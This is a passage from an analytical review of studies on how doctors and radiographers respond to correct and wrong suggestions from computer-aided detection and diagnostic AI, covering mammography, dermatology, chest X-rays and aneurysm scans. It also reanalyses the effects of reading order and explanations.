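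The bell-curve model of detection, which suggested that general reluctance lay behind much of Taib and colleagues' result, gives a similar answer here. The difference in false alarms corresponds to a threshold about a third of a standard deviation higher with CAD. Applied to the unaided results, that shift alone predicts the following:

| Cancers | Recalled without CAD | Predicted from a stricter threshold alone | Recalled with CAD |
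|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 90% | 83% | 81% |
| Marked only in the wrong places | 66% | 53% | 53% |
| Unmarked | 46% | 33% | 21% |

On this estimate, a stricter threshold explains about 13 of the 18 points, and only the unmarked cancers need further explanation. The estimate is rough. Alberdi and colleagues also give overall specificities of 86% and 90%, which differ slightly from their breakdown and imply a smaller shift in threshold. That shift would explain about 8 points. Even so, wrong marks seem to have done little harm of their own, while the absence of any mark probably did some.

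The stricter threshold may have had nothing to do with CAD, since two groups of readers can differ in how readily they recall. But CAD might also have caused it. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, suggests that readers who know marks are coming may be more inclined to leave a doubtful case alone at first, expecting the program to alert them if it matters. They would then recall fewer women without reversing a decision because of the program. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues that fits this idea. People who expected CAD to follow covered less of the image in their first search than people who had no CAD.

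Newer software can raise or lower readers' thresholds. The radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment became stricter about calling cancer when they used AI. That change alone would have lowered their sensitivity to about 59%, but sensitivity fell only to 75%. The AI must therefore also have helped them tell cancers from healthy breasts, unless they had improved with practice.

*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six radiologists reading chest X-rays with the help of a program. In its more sensitive setting, the program flagged 97% of lung opacities but correctly cleared only 39% of X-rays without one. With its help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 89% to 92% and their specificity fell from 55% to 52%. Like Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' readers,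 they moved towards the software's balance between misses and false alarms.

### The same fifty readers with and without CAD

The earlier British trial is a useful check because it compared the same readers with and without CAD. Taylor and colleagues had 50 readers interpret 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, under both conditions. They randomised the order of the two readings and left at least a week between them. On average, CAD made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues then divided the results by whether the program had been right, in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (2005).

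| Cases | Reader's error rate without CAD | Reader's error rate with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the program marked correctly | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Cancers the program missed | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| All cancers | 24.7% | 24.2% |
| Healthy, no marks | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| Healthy, with marks | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Readers using CAD missed 59.4% of the cancers that the program missed (c), close to the 61% in the follow-up experiment. Without CAD, they missed 57.1% of the same cancers (N). Only about 2 points therefore came from reading with CAD, and even that difference could be due to chance. Almost all the shared error came from hard cases. Subtracting the unaided miss rate for all cancers, 24.7%, from the 59.4% would wrongly attribute about 35 points to CAD.

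The mix of cancers in the two sets does not explain why misses increased by 18 points in the follow-up but 2 in the trial. The follow-up set had more unmarked cancers, on which misses increased the most. But if misses on wrongly marked and unmarked cancers had increased as much in the trial as they did in the follow-up, the trial's overall increase would still have been between 15 and 18 points. That is above the rough 95% interval for the observed increase, which ends at about 7 points.

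Part of the gap may be real, because readers could have learned to trust unmarked mammograms during the trial. Each of the trial's three sets contained one or two unmarked cancers and between 6 and 11 unmarked healthy cases, so an unmarked case was usually healthy. In the follow-up, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire, and four of them had not noticed the change. They thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before, although this time it had missed two-thirds. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the two groups of readers. The trial avoided that problem, so it is the better guide to how much CAD changed decisions on average.

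Readers changed their decisions far more often than the averages show. On the cancers that the program missed, 89 decisions were right without CAD and wrong with it, while 73 were wrong without CAD and right with it. Most of these changes must be ordinary variation between two readings of the same mammogram. The difference, 16 decisions out of about 750, is the best estimate of the net harm. On the cancers that the program marked correctly, 113 decisions got worse and 147 got better. The balance between better and worse differed between the two groups of cancers by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03), so the program's output did affect decisions, though only slightly.

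A change of threshold explains the trial's results less well than the follow-up's. False alarms fell sharply among healthy women whose mammograms had no marks, but not among those with marks. If readers had become generally stricter about recalling women, they should have recalled fewer in both groups. The absence of marks seems to have reassured them about particular cases.

The later analysis of readers' notes supports this. On 45 mammograms with cancers that at least one reader had missed, an expert identified 82 cancerous spots. When the program failed to mark a spot correctly, readers noted it 4.7 percentage points less often with CAD than without, and rated it as suspicious 3.7 points less often. When the program marked a spot correctly, they noted it 1.6 points more often with CAD and rated it as suspicious 2.0 points more often. These effects are small, but they go in opposite directions,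 which a general change of threshold would not produce. Alberdi and colleagues' handbook chapter describes a similar result from a study by Taplin and colleagues, in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, the radiologists were better at recognising visible cancers that the program marked and worse at recognising those it did not.

Observations of readers at work suggest how this happens. The manufacturer intended the marks only to draw attention to places a reader might overlook. But Alberdi and colleagues report that readers also used them to decide about things they had already seen, and sometimes treated a missing mark as a reason not to recall a woman. The researchers found no evidence in these experiments that readers had stopped searching carefully, but could not rule it out.

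A missing mark does make cancer less likely, but readers can give it too much weight. Suppose a reader is unsure about a faint sign and the program has not marked it. If the reader treats the missing mark as an independent second opinion, they will lean towards "healthy", even though the program may have missed the sign for the same reason that it looked faint to them. Researchers call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) splits the resulting loss into two parts. The AI adds less information than it would if its evidence were separate from the human's, and the human counts the shared evidence twice.

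Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* to show that a person who makes this mistake can become less accurate when given a more capable AI. Trusting the AI too little can partly compensate. Shared difficulty and influence are not fully separate, because hard cases are also where readers are most likely to need the suggestion and least able to judge how reliable it is.

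Shared difficulty also limits how much a program can help. In the trial, unaided readers made 741 errors on cancers, and 427 of these were on the quarter of the cancers that the program missed too. If readers had acted on every correct mark and ignored every wrong one, their miss rate would have fallen only from 24.7% to 14.3%. Strigini and colleagues use invented but realistic numbers to compare two improvements a designer could make. Cutting the program's failures on easy cases by 90% lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers catch most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on hard cases, which are only 10% of the cancers, lowers it to 17.1%.

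### Did CAD make the best readers worse?

An average effect near zero can hide gains for some readers and losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for such differences in the trial's data. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of the 50 readers who missed it without CAD. They measured a reader's skill, also without CAD, as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

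The team then fitted two statistical models (logistic regressions), one for readings without CAD and one for readings with it. Each model estimates the probability that a reader of a given skill will recall a woman whose cancer is of a given difficulty. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives the estimated effect of CAD at that level of skill and difficulty. A plot of these effects suggested that CAD helped most readers on easier cancers and hindered the most skilled readers on harder ones.

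To check this against the actual decisions, the team divided the readers at a skill of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. For the 44 less skilled readers, sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points with CAD (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more correct decisions out of nearly 2,000. For the six most skilled readers, sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 89.

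Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and the result for the six readers needs particular caution. The team chose both dividing lines after looking at the plot, placing them where the effect seemed to change, and the intervals do not account for that choice. Six people are also too few to represent skilled readers in general, no matter how many decisions each one makes.

Luck may explain some of the fall as well. Skill here means performance in the unaided session, so the top six probably included some readers who had done unusually well that time. Such readers would tend to do worse on a second reading, with or without CAD (regression to the mean). Without CAD, the six had found 40% of the harder cancers, while the other 44 had found 29%. A fall of 14.5 points took the six to about 26%, slightly below the others' unaided rate. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that regression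 to the mean had much influence, because skill and sensitivity were not significantly correlated in the unaided session (p = 0.08). But a nonsignificant result among 50 readers doesn't rule out a correlation, and the six did have higher sensitivity on the harder cancers.

The analysis of readers' notes dealt with this problem by measuring skill and difficulty over both sessions together. It still found signs of harm among the most skilled 10–20% of readers, on spots of moderate difficulty. But the program had marked those spots correctly, so the readers cannot have missed them by following a wrong suggestion. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks may mainly distract such readers, or that these readers had seen so many false marks that they learned to discount a mark on anything doubtful.

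The 2013 analysis does not link the harm to wrong output either. When the team looked separately at cancers with correct and incorrect output, it found no significant effect on the six readers for either group of cancers. The trial gives some reason to suspect that CAD hindered its best readers. Wrong suggestions are a plausible cause, because the program had missed most of the harder cancers, but the trial provides little evidence that they were responsible.

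## Do dermatologists, chest X-ray readers and others follow wrong suggestions too?

Wrong suggestions also mislead doctors who diagnose skin lesions, read chest X-rays or look for aneurysms, although few of these doctors follow them as often as the least experienced radiologists did in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment. Some of the largest experiments come from dermatology, where doctors can judge a photo of a lesion on a phone. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and Rinner describe an online test with 302 participants from 41 countries. Over half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the rest were dermatologists in training or general practitioners.

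The raters worked through batches of 28 images, choosing among seven diagnoses that ranged from ordinary moles to melanoma. They answered first without help, then saw a neural network's output and could change their answers. When the output gave a probability for each diagnosis, the raters' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. This was about as good as the network alone, which scored 77.7% averaged across the seven diagnoses.

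In the same test, when the network's top diagnosis differed from an expert's first answer, the expert changed that answer 29.8% of the time if confident and 53.9% of the time if not. Tschandl and Rinner judged confidence by speed rather than by asking the experts, and counted an answer as confident if it came faster than the rater's own average. The margins of error are wide (14% to 45% for confident answers and 33% to 75% for the others) because only 15 raters had more than ten years' experience.

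The network was right in many of the disagreements, so these percentages aren't rates of following wrong suggestions. Confident experts changed three in ten disputed diagnoses and ended up no more accurate (−0.7 points, 95% interval −6.8 to 5.4), so the harmful changes must have roughly cancelled out the helpful ones. Experts who were not confident gained 13.4 points. Tschandl and Rinner suggest that experts should ignore the network when they feel sure of a diagnosis, which would have made little difference to the confident experts' accuracy. The least experienced raters tended to accept the network's contradicting diagnosis even when they had answered confidently.

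### Switching the network's top answer

A second experiment, with 155 raters, included planted errors. Raters saw the network's real output for 15 of the 17 images in each batch. Seven of those 15 came from the same collection as before, one for each diagnosis, and eight were pictures that patients had taken of their own skin. For the other two images, the researchers switched the probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis had the highest one. About 12% of the images therefore had planted errors, in addition to any mistakes of the network's own.

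The median rater gained 9.5 percentage points over their unaided accuracy with the ordinary output and lost 6.3 points with the switched output. In Springer Nature Communities' *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, the researchers call the switch a simulation of "rogue" AI and say that both novices and experts did worse with it than with no AI. The claim about experts is based on the 14 raters in this experiment with more than ten years' experience.

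If the two medians were averages, raters would do worse overall with the AI than alone only if its output were switched on more than about 60% of images. Below that rate, average accuracy would hide the harm. The loss is also much smaller than in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. If raters could correctly diagnose about 64% of the switched images alone, as in the first experiment, they lost roughly one correct answer in ten because of the switch.

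Some of these errors were probably easy to reject, because a diagnosis picked at random from six wrong ones will often look absurd, and the researchers switched diagnoses only on images that the network had diagnosed correctly. But they also gave the wrong diagnosis the probability that the network had assigned to the right one. In the first experiment, raters changed their answers more often when the network assigned a much higher probability to its own diagnosis than to theirs.

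### Dermatologists who ignored most of the advice

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) studied 223 dermatologists, mostly recruited through the German professional association, with an average of 15 years' experience. They classified each of 24 lesions as benign or malignant, saw advice from an AI and then gave a final answer. The experimenters made the advice wrong for five of the lesions.

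Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the data and found that accuracy on those five lesions fell from 51.0% before the advice to 43.9% after it. The unaided error rate, N, was therefore 49.0% and the conditional error probability, c, was 56.1%. The dependence coefficient, d, expresses the difference as a share of the correct answers that the readers had to lose:

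d = (c − N)/(1 − N) = 7.1/51.0, or about 14%.

An accuracy of 51% is no better than guessing between benign and malignant, so these five lesions were very hard. On the other 19, the dermatologists' first answers were wrong only about a third of the time. Although the AI's errors were planted, they happened to fall on the harder lesions, so the AI was still wrong where dermatologists were more often wrong. About 87% of the final errors on the five lesions had been made before the advice appeared. Because there were only two possible answers, the wrong advice matched the answer of any dermatologist who had already made the mistake.

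The dermatologists rarely changed their answers when the AI disagreed, whether it was right or wrong. When their first answer was correct and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 decisions (85.6%). When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 decisions (10.0%). They therefore gave up 14% of their correct answers and 10% of their incorrect ones, which suggests that they could not tell good advice from bad. Part of the difference between these rates may be because the lesions with wrong advice were harder and left them less sure.

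Accuracy over all 24 lesions still rose, by about one percentage point. The AI was right on most lesions, so it had more than twice as many chances to correct an answer as to spoil one. Küper and colleagues also measured reliance separately and found that the dermatologists relied only very slightly more on correct advice than on incorrect advice.

### A language model's own mistakes

Physicians who listen more to advice gain more when it is right and lose more when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 text-only multiple-choice questions each. After answering, the physicians saw a language model's answer, with the passages it had cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could revise their own. All the wrong suggestions were the model's own mistakes, because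 the researchers planted none.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts can also be used to calculate how the physicians did in the 92 of 736 decisions where the model was wrong. In those 92, they made 44 errors by themselves (N = 48%) and 61 after seeing the model's answer (c = 66%). They abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted (d = 35%). When the model was right and they were wrong, they switched 64% of the time, so unlike the German dermatologists, they followed good advice much more often than bad.

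Physicians gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when they judged that at least one cited passage supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. This doesn't prove that the citations misled them, because they rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, and a physician who was already starting to accept that answer may have been more likely to find support for it. Chanda and colleagues caution that they did not vary the citations experimentally and that the numbers are small.

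Liu also calculated error rates before and after wrong advice for two experiments outside medicine. In one, 244 people without special expertise assigned pictures to art periods. In the other, 258 people recruited online planned trips. The table compares all four experiments. In each, people answered before they saw any advice.

| Task | People | N when advice was wrong | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
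| Planning trips | 258 online participants | 53% | 54% | 3% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 223 dermatologists | 49% | 56% | 14% |
| Identifying art periods | 244 non-experts | 49% | 66% | 34% |
| Answering dermatology questions | 46 physicians | 48% | 66% | 35% |

All four groups were wrong about half the time before they saw the wrong advice, but d ranged from 3% to 35%. Physicians answering questions in their own field lost about as large a share of their correct answers as non-experts judging art, so expertise does not explain the order. A general willingness to take advice fits better. When the advice was right and the person was wrong, dermatologists classifying lesions switched 10% of the time, non-experts judging art 31%, and physicians answering questions 64%. However, the tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

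The trip-planning experiment shows why N matters. Final accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across its six versions. But accuracy had varied almost as much before the advice appeared, and the advice lowered it by less than two points on average. Someone who saw only the final scores could wrongly conclude that complicated trips make people gullible.

### When there are few correct answers to lose

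Members of the public also follow wrong suggestions about moles. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had 623 people without medical training judge whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Its help raised overall accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but on the two images it got wrong, accuracy fell by 15 to 21 points, depending on how it explained its answer.

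Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and describe them as resilient because they benefited from the AI whether or not it was right. But the physicians had a much harder task than the public. They had to name the disease in free text, and without AI their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice couldn't lower that score by much, and it might even have helped by prompting physicians to reconsider a wrong diagnosis. The fact that their accuracy didn't fall is therefore weak evidence that physicians resist wrong suggestions when they know the answer. The study also included 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians, because the researchers recognised that the results for physicians and the public are not directly comparable.

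### Does it matter whether the advice comes from an AI?

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) directly tested whether doctors reading chest X-rays defer to software more than to a colleague. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Everyone reviewed the same eight cases. Each came with a short history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis, which was correct for six cases and incorrect for two. The study randomized which two were incorrect for each participant, so every X-ray came with correct advice for some readers and incorrect advice for others.

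Human experts had written all the advice. Half the participants saw it attributed to "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the other half to "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. The instructions said that each performed on a par with experts in the field.

Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy under either label. The radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 points. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. This suggests that anchoring on the suggested diagnosis, or ordinary trust in a competent adviser, can explain most of the effect without special deference to machines.

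A modest effect of the label remains possible. For radiologists, the 95% interval is wide enough that one label could double the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with the other. The experiment also involved an AI and a human with equally good reputations. In a real hospital, a doctor may have much stronger views about a particular program or colleague.

The radiologists rated the quality of the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. Asking reviewers whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out how much it influences them. Both groups of physicians were less confident in their incorrect diagnoses than in their correct ones, so they did have some sense of when they were going wrong.

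Nobody in Gaube and colleagues' experiment read the cases without advice, so N is unknown and the 40-point gap includes the help that readers got from correct advice. Participants answered by agreeing or disagreeing with the suggested diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues counted them as correct if they rejected a wrong diagnosis, even if the alternative they proposed was also wrong, so the true share of wrong diagnoses was probably higher than the recorded share.

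The harm was especially large on two X-rays with abnormalities in well-known blind spots, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. Readers given the right diagnosis knew where to look, while the wrong diagnosis came with plausible findings that drew attention elsewhere. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' mammography experiment, the software likewise influenced readers most where the evidence in the image was faint.

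### Are some readers susceptible and others immune?

Gaube and colleagues found that 27.5% of the radiologists accepted the wrong diagnosis in both of their cases with wrong advice, and 28.3% rejected it in both. They call the first group susceptible and the second critical. If the two groups were really different kinds of radiologist, one that follows advice blindly and one that checks it, a hospital could choose its reviewers from the second.

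But the same pattern would appear if all radiologists were equally likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Suppose each has a 50% chance of doing so in each case, which is close to the 49.6% average failure rate implied by the observed shares. If the two cases are independent, on average a quarter of radiologists will fail both, a quarter will pass both and half will fail one. The average failure rate for the other physicians is 62%.

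| Group | Failed both | Failed one | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, observed | 27.5% | 44.2% | 28.3% |
| Radiologists, if all fail 50% of the time | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Other physicians, observed | 41.7% | 40.9% | 17.3% |
| Other physicians, if all fail 62% of the time | 39% | 47% | 14% |

In each group, slightly more people than expected failed both or passed both. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.17 for the radiologists and 0.14 for the others, so chance could easily produce either difference. But the two differences are in the same direction, so some real variation between readers is likely. Taken at face value, the radiologists' results imply that individual failure rates have a standard deviation of about 17 points around the average of 50%.

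Even then, we can't learn much about any one radiologist from two cases. Under a common model of such variation (a beta distribution), we would expect a radiologist who failed both cases to accept about 60% of further wrong diagnoses, and one who passed both to accept about 39%. Gaube and colleagues also tested whether traits such as attitudes to AI and years of practice predict susceptibility. None did so significantly, although more experienced radiologists were more accurate overall.

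The art experiment that Liu reanalysed is more informative about differences between people, because each participant received five pieces of wrong advice and 19 of right advice. Participants who lost less accuracy under wrong advice tended to score lower when the advice was right (a correlation of −0.61), so those who resisted wrong advice largely resisted right advice too. The same association was weaker among the dermatologists. An employer who selected reviewers only for resisting wrong suggestions might end up with people who gain little from correct ones.

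### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) studied false-positive suggestions from a commercial program. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms on 20 brain scans, once with the program and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the program had marked at least one normal blood vessel as an aneurysm. When using the program, the readers saw its marks before the original images. They had first seen five examples in which the program was right.

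The readers rated each stretch of artery on a four-point scale, from "certainly absent" to "certainly present". The table shows how often they chose "certainly absent" for places the program wrongly marked.

| Readers | "Certainly absent" without AI | "Certainly absent" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (residents) | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced (radiologists) | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
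| Very experienced (neuroradiologists) | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false alarms clearly influenced the residents, who had a year or less of experience with brain imaging. These residents also recommended 21 further MRI scans instead of 9. The most experienced readers' recommendations barely changed. But each group had only three readers, so the 30 ratings in each cell come from three people looking at the same few scans. That is too few people and scans to establish that neuroradiologists in general are unaffected by false alarms.

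Many of the residents' rating changes were probably too small to produce a wrong diagnosis. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a much smaller drop than in their "certainly absent" ratings, and the fall could be due to chance. Despite the program's false alarms, the residents found every aneurysm with its help, compared with 69% without it.

Doctors may also act on a false alarm that they don't believe. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. An extra scan therefore doesn't prove that the AI changed anyone's opinion. This pressure pushes only toward follow-up, because a doctor who wrongly overrules a mark leaves a record of the mistake.

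The experiment did not test what happens when the program misses an aneurysm. Many readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned it to catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might have missed. This assumption could make the program's misses more dangerous than its false alarms, as in Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment, where readers missed more cancers with AI but rejected more of its false alarms.

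### Radiographers and an AI that was often wrong

Radiographers, who take X-ray images and in some countries also help interpret them, took part in an online experiment with an unusually poor AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers each judged three examinations of the arm or hand from a set of 21. The AI had done well on images like those in its training data but was right on only 12 of these 21. In one case it displayed 99.3% confidence in an incorrect diagnosis.

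After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students reported changing their minds 32.7% of the time and radiographers 19.3%. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. This is a d of about 16% for students and 6% for radiographers. The direction matches the results for aneurysms, but the evidence is weak because the final scores come from only 53 judgments by students and 39 by radiographers. The scores before and after seeing the AI's diagnosis are also not quite comparable, because participants first judged each image separately and then gave a verdict on the whole examination.

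Shared difficulty was absent here, or even reversed. Before any AI feedback, participants were right on 62% of the judgments the AI later got wrong and only 49% of those it got right. One possible reason is that participants did better on examinations with a fracture or other abnormality than on normal ones. If the AI's mistakes were mostly missed abnormalities, they would have fallen on the cases people found easier. With 21 examinations, the reversal may also be an accident of which ones were selected. Even so, N has to be measured on the cases a program gets wrong, since it isn't always higher there than overall.

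Participants' trust in AI fell during the experiment, from about 4 to a little over 3 on a scale of 0 to 5, although nobody told them which of its diagnoses were wrong. They may have noticed some of the mistakes. Some participants dropped out before the final rating, which could explain part of the fall.

People may adjust too slowly when a good system gets worse. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which people chose chess moves with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time for the first 20 problems and 20% of the time for the last ten. In the ten problems before the change, participants' final moves were good 70% of the time. That fell to 21% over the next five problems and recovered only to 33% over the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so the advice caused most of the fall.

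## Do experience, reading order, explanations and warnings reduce the effect?

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) examined experience, reading order and explanations in one experiment. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read the same 200 mammograms three times, with at least a month between readings. They read first without AI, then with an AI program's grades, and finally with the grades plus heatmaps, coloured overlays showing the parts of an image that most influenced the program. For 60 of the mammograms, the researchers shifted the AI's grade by one BI-RADS category without telling the readers.

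Sometimes the grade appeared before the radiologist had decided (AI-first reading) and sometimes afterwards (AI-second reading). AuntMinnieEurope gives the results for the shifted grades.

| | Grades only | Grades and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first: reader followed the wrong grade | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI-second: reader changed a correct grade to the wrong one | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

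Heatmaps appear to halve the effect of a wrong AI grade, and answering before seeing that grade hardly seems to reduce it. Both conclusions depend on how the team counted and on the order in which the readers did the three rounds.

### Two rates that count different things

A radiologist whose first grade was already wrong can't change it from right to wrong, so the AI-second rate should leave out such readings. It seems to include them, because its total of 180 is exactly half of the 360 readings that six readers would make of 60 shifted grades. The rates by experience support this. Two readers would have had 60 shifted grades between them in AI-second reading, and the published rates of 38.3% for the least experienced pair and 28.3% for the most experienced match 23 and 17 out of 60. If only readings that began with a correct grade had been counted, the totals would almost certainly have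 been below 60 and different for each pair.

The radiologists' accuracy without AI was 86.2% on the 140 mammograms with unaltered grades. If their first grades were equally accurate on the other 60 mammograms, about 155 of those 180 first grades were correct, and the radiologists abandoned 61 of the correct grades, or 39%. If their first grades were less accurate, the share of correct grades they abandoned was higher.

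The AI-first rate may overstate the AI's influence, because some readers would have chosen the same wrong grade without seeing it. Suppose this would have happened in 7% of cases, or about 13 of 180. The 65 AI-first readings in the table's first row already include these cases. The 61 AI-second readings exclude them, because readers who started with the wrong grade had nothing to change. Adding 13 to the 61 gives 74 of 180, or 41%, which is higher than the AI-first rate. The 7% is invented, but the example shows that the similarity between the AI-first rate (36.1%) and the AI-second rate (33.9%) is weak evidence about whether order matters.

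Pesapane and colleagues recommend that radiologists first read the images without AI and record their impression. The record would show when the AI had changed a radiologist's mind, but the study's results give little reason to think it would prevent the change.

### What happens when readers answer first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders using the same measures. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI program gave its confidence in each finding as a percentage and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output along with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the output and could then revise them.

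The AI-first group reported 71% of the findings that the program flagged, and the AI-second group reported 65%. To isolate the effect of the flag, Fogliato and colleagues compared findings just above and just below 60% confidence, the threshold for flagging. Findings at 59% and 61% should be much alike, except that only those at 61% are flagged. At the threshold, the share of findings reported jumped by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and by 11 points in the AI-second group. But the AI-second radiologists had answered before any flags appeared and changed very few answers, so most of their jump probably came from differences between the findings on either side of the threshold. The 13-point gap between the groups is therefore a better estimate of how much a flag influences someone who sees it from the start.

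The researchers measured accuracy separately for findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, because the "true" answers came from other radiologists' votes. When the program was wrong about these findings, accuracy was 62% in the AI-first group and 66% in the AI-second group, so the conditional error probability, c, was 38% and 34% respectively. When the program was right, accuracy was 96% in the AI-first group and 94% in the AI-second group. The difference when the program was wrong could be due to chance, but the groups also differed in how often they agreed with the program overall, which makes a real effect of order more likely.

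Answering first seems to have protected these radiologists by making them ignore nearly all the advice, good or bad. They changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the program. With the accuracies above, AI-second reading is 4 points more accurate than AI-first reading when the program is wrong and 2 points less accurate when it is right. It therefore raises average accuracy only if the program errs on more than a third of findings, and this program erred on about 6%. On these figures, a hospital that cares mainly about average accuracy should prefer AI-first reading, while one that needs people to catch the program's mistakes might accept a lower average for a slightly lower c.

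The AI-second group also found the program less useful, calling it helpful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. The gap widened as the experiment went on. On a seven-point scale, the AI-second group rated the program's effect on their speed at 2.5, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group, although both groups averaged just over three minutes per X-ray. Reopening a finished decision may have felt like extra work.

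Reading order also affected when radiologists wanted a colleague's opinion. When radiologists reported something that the program had not flagged, the AI-first group wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and the AI-second group 6%. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. AI-first readers seem to have treated a disagreement with the program as a reason to get help. But when they and the program both reported a finding, they wanted a second opinion only 1% of the time, compared with 3% in the AI-second group. If an AI-first reader accepts a false alarm, it could therefore be less likely to be corrected.

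Reading order mattered little for critical findings that the program flagged. The AI-first group reported 67% of them and the AI-second group 65%, compared with 76% and 65% for less serious findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. If so, an average over many minor findings will overstate how much order matters for critical ones. However, the team noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and the groups were small.

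The researchers also suggest a compromise in which radiologists see the AI's output from the start but must write down why they disagree with it on critical findings. This might catch careless disagreements. But it would also make agreeing easier than disagreeing, so readers might accept more wrong suggestions.

Other experiments mostly suggest that people are less misled by wrong advice if they answer before seeing it. In Barinov and colleagues' study, suggestions influenced radiologists less when shown after the radiologists' own reading. In Kunar's laboratory experiments on CAD, participants missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after an initial search. Fogliato and colleagues cite two studies of people without professional training. Answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice in one and made no difference in the other.

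Pesapane and colleagues' radiologists were far more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists. They gave up about 39% of their correct first grades, if the estimate above is right, while the veterinary radiologists revised about 5% of all answers that conflicted with the AI. One reason may be that moving a mammogram's grade by one category is a smaller change than reversing a judgment about whether a finding is present. The mammogram readers also had only one grade to reconsider, while the veterinary radiologists had 33 separate answers. Recording a first answer may therefore protect readers more when they make yes-or-no judgments than when they choose a grade on a scale.

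### Did the heatmaps help, or the third reading?

All six readers in Pesapane and colleagues' study saw the heatmaps in the third and last round. By then they had read the 200 mammograms twice and had seen the AI give 60 wrong grades, so they might have followed fewer wrong grades in that round even without heatmaps. They may have remembered some cases, despite the gap of a month or more, or learned to distrust the AI.

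People can lose trust in an AI without anyone telling them which answers were wrong, as the radiographers did in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, but the least experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment still rated the software highly at the end. Learning could account for some or all of the improvement in the third round, but the published rates aren't enough to determine how much.

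The existing data could help settle this. If readers were learning to distrust the AI, they should have followed fewer wrong grades late in the second round than early in it. If the number they followed fell suddenly when the heatmaps appeared, that would be better evidence that the heatmaps were responsible. A new experiment could give half the readers the heatmaps in the second round and the other half in the third.
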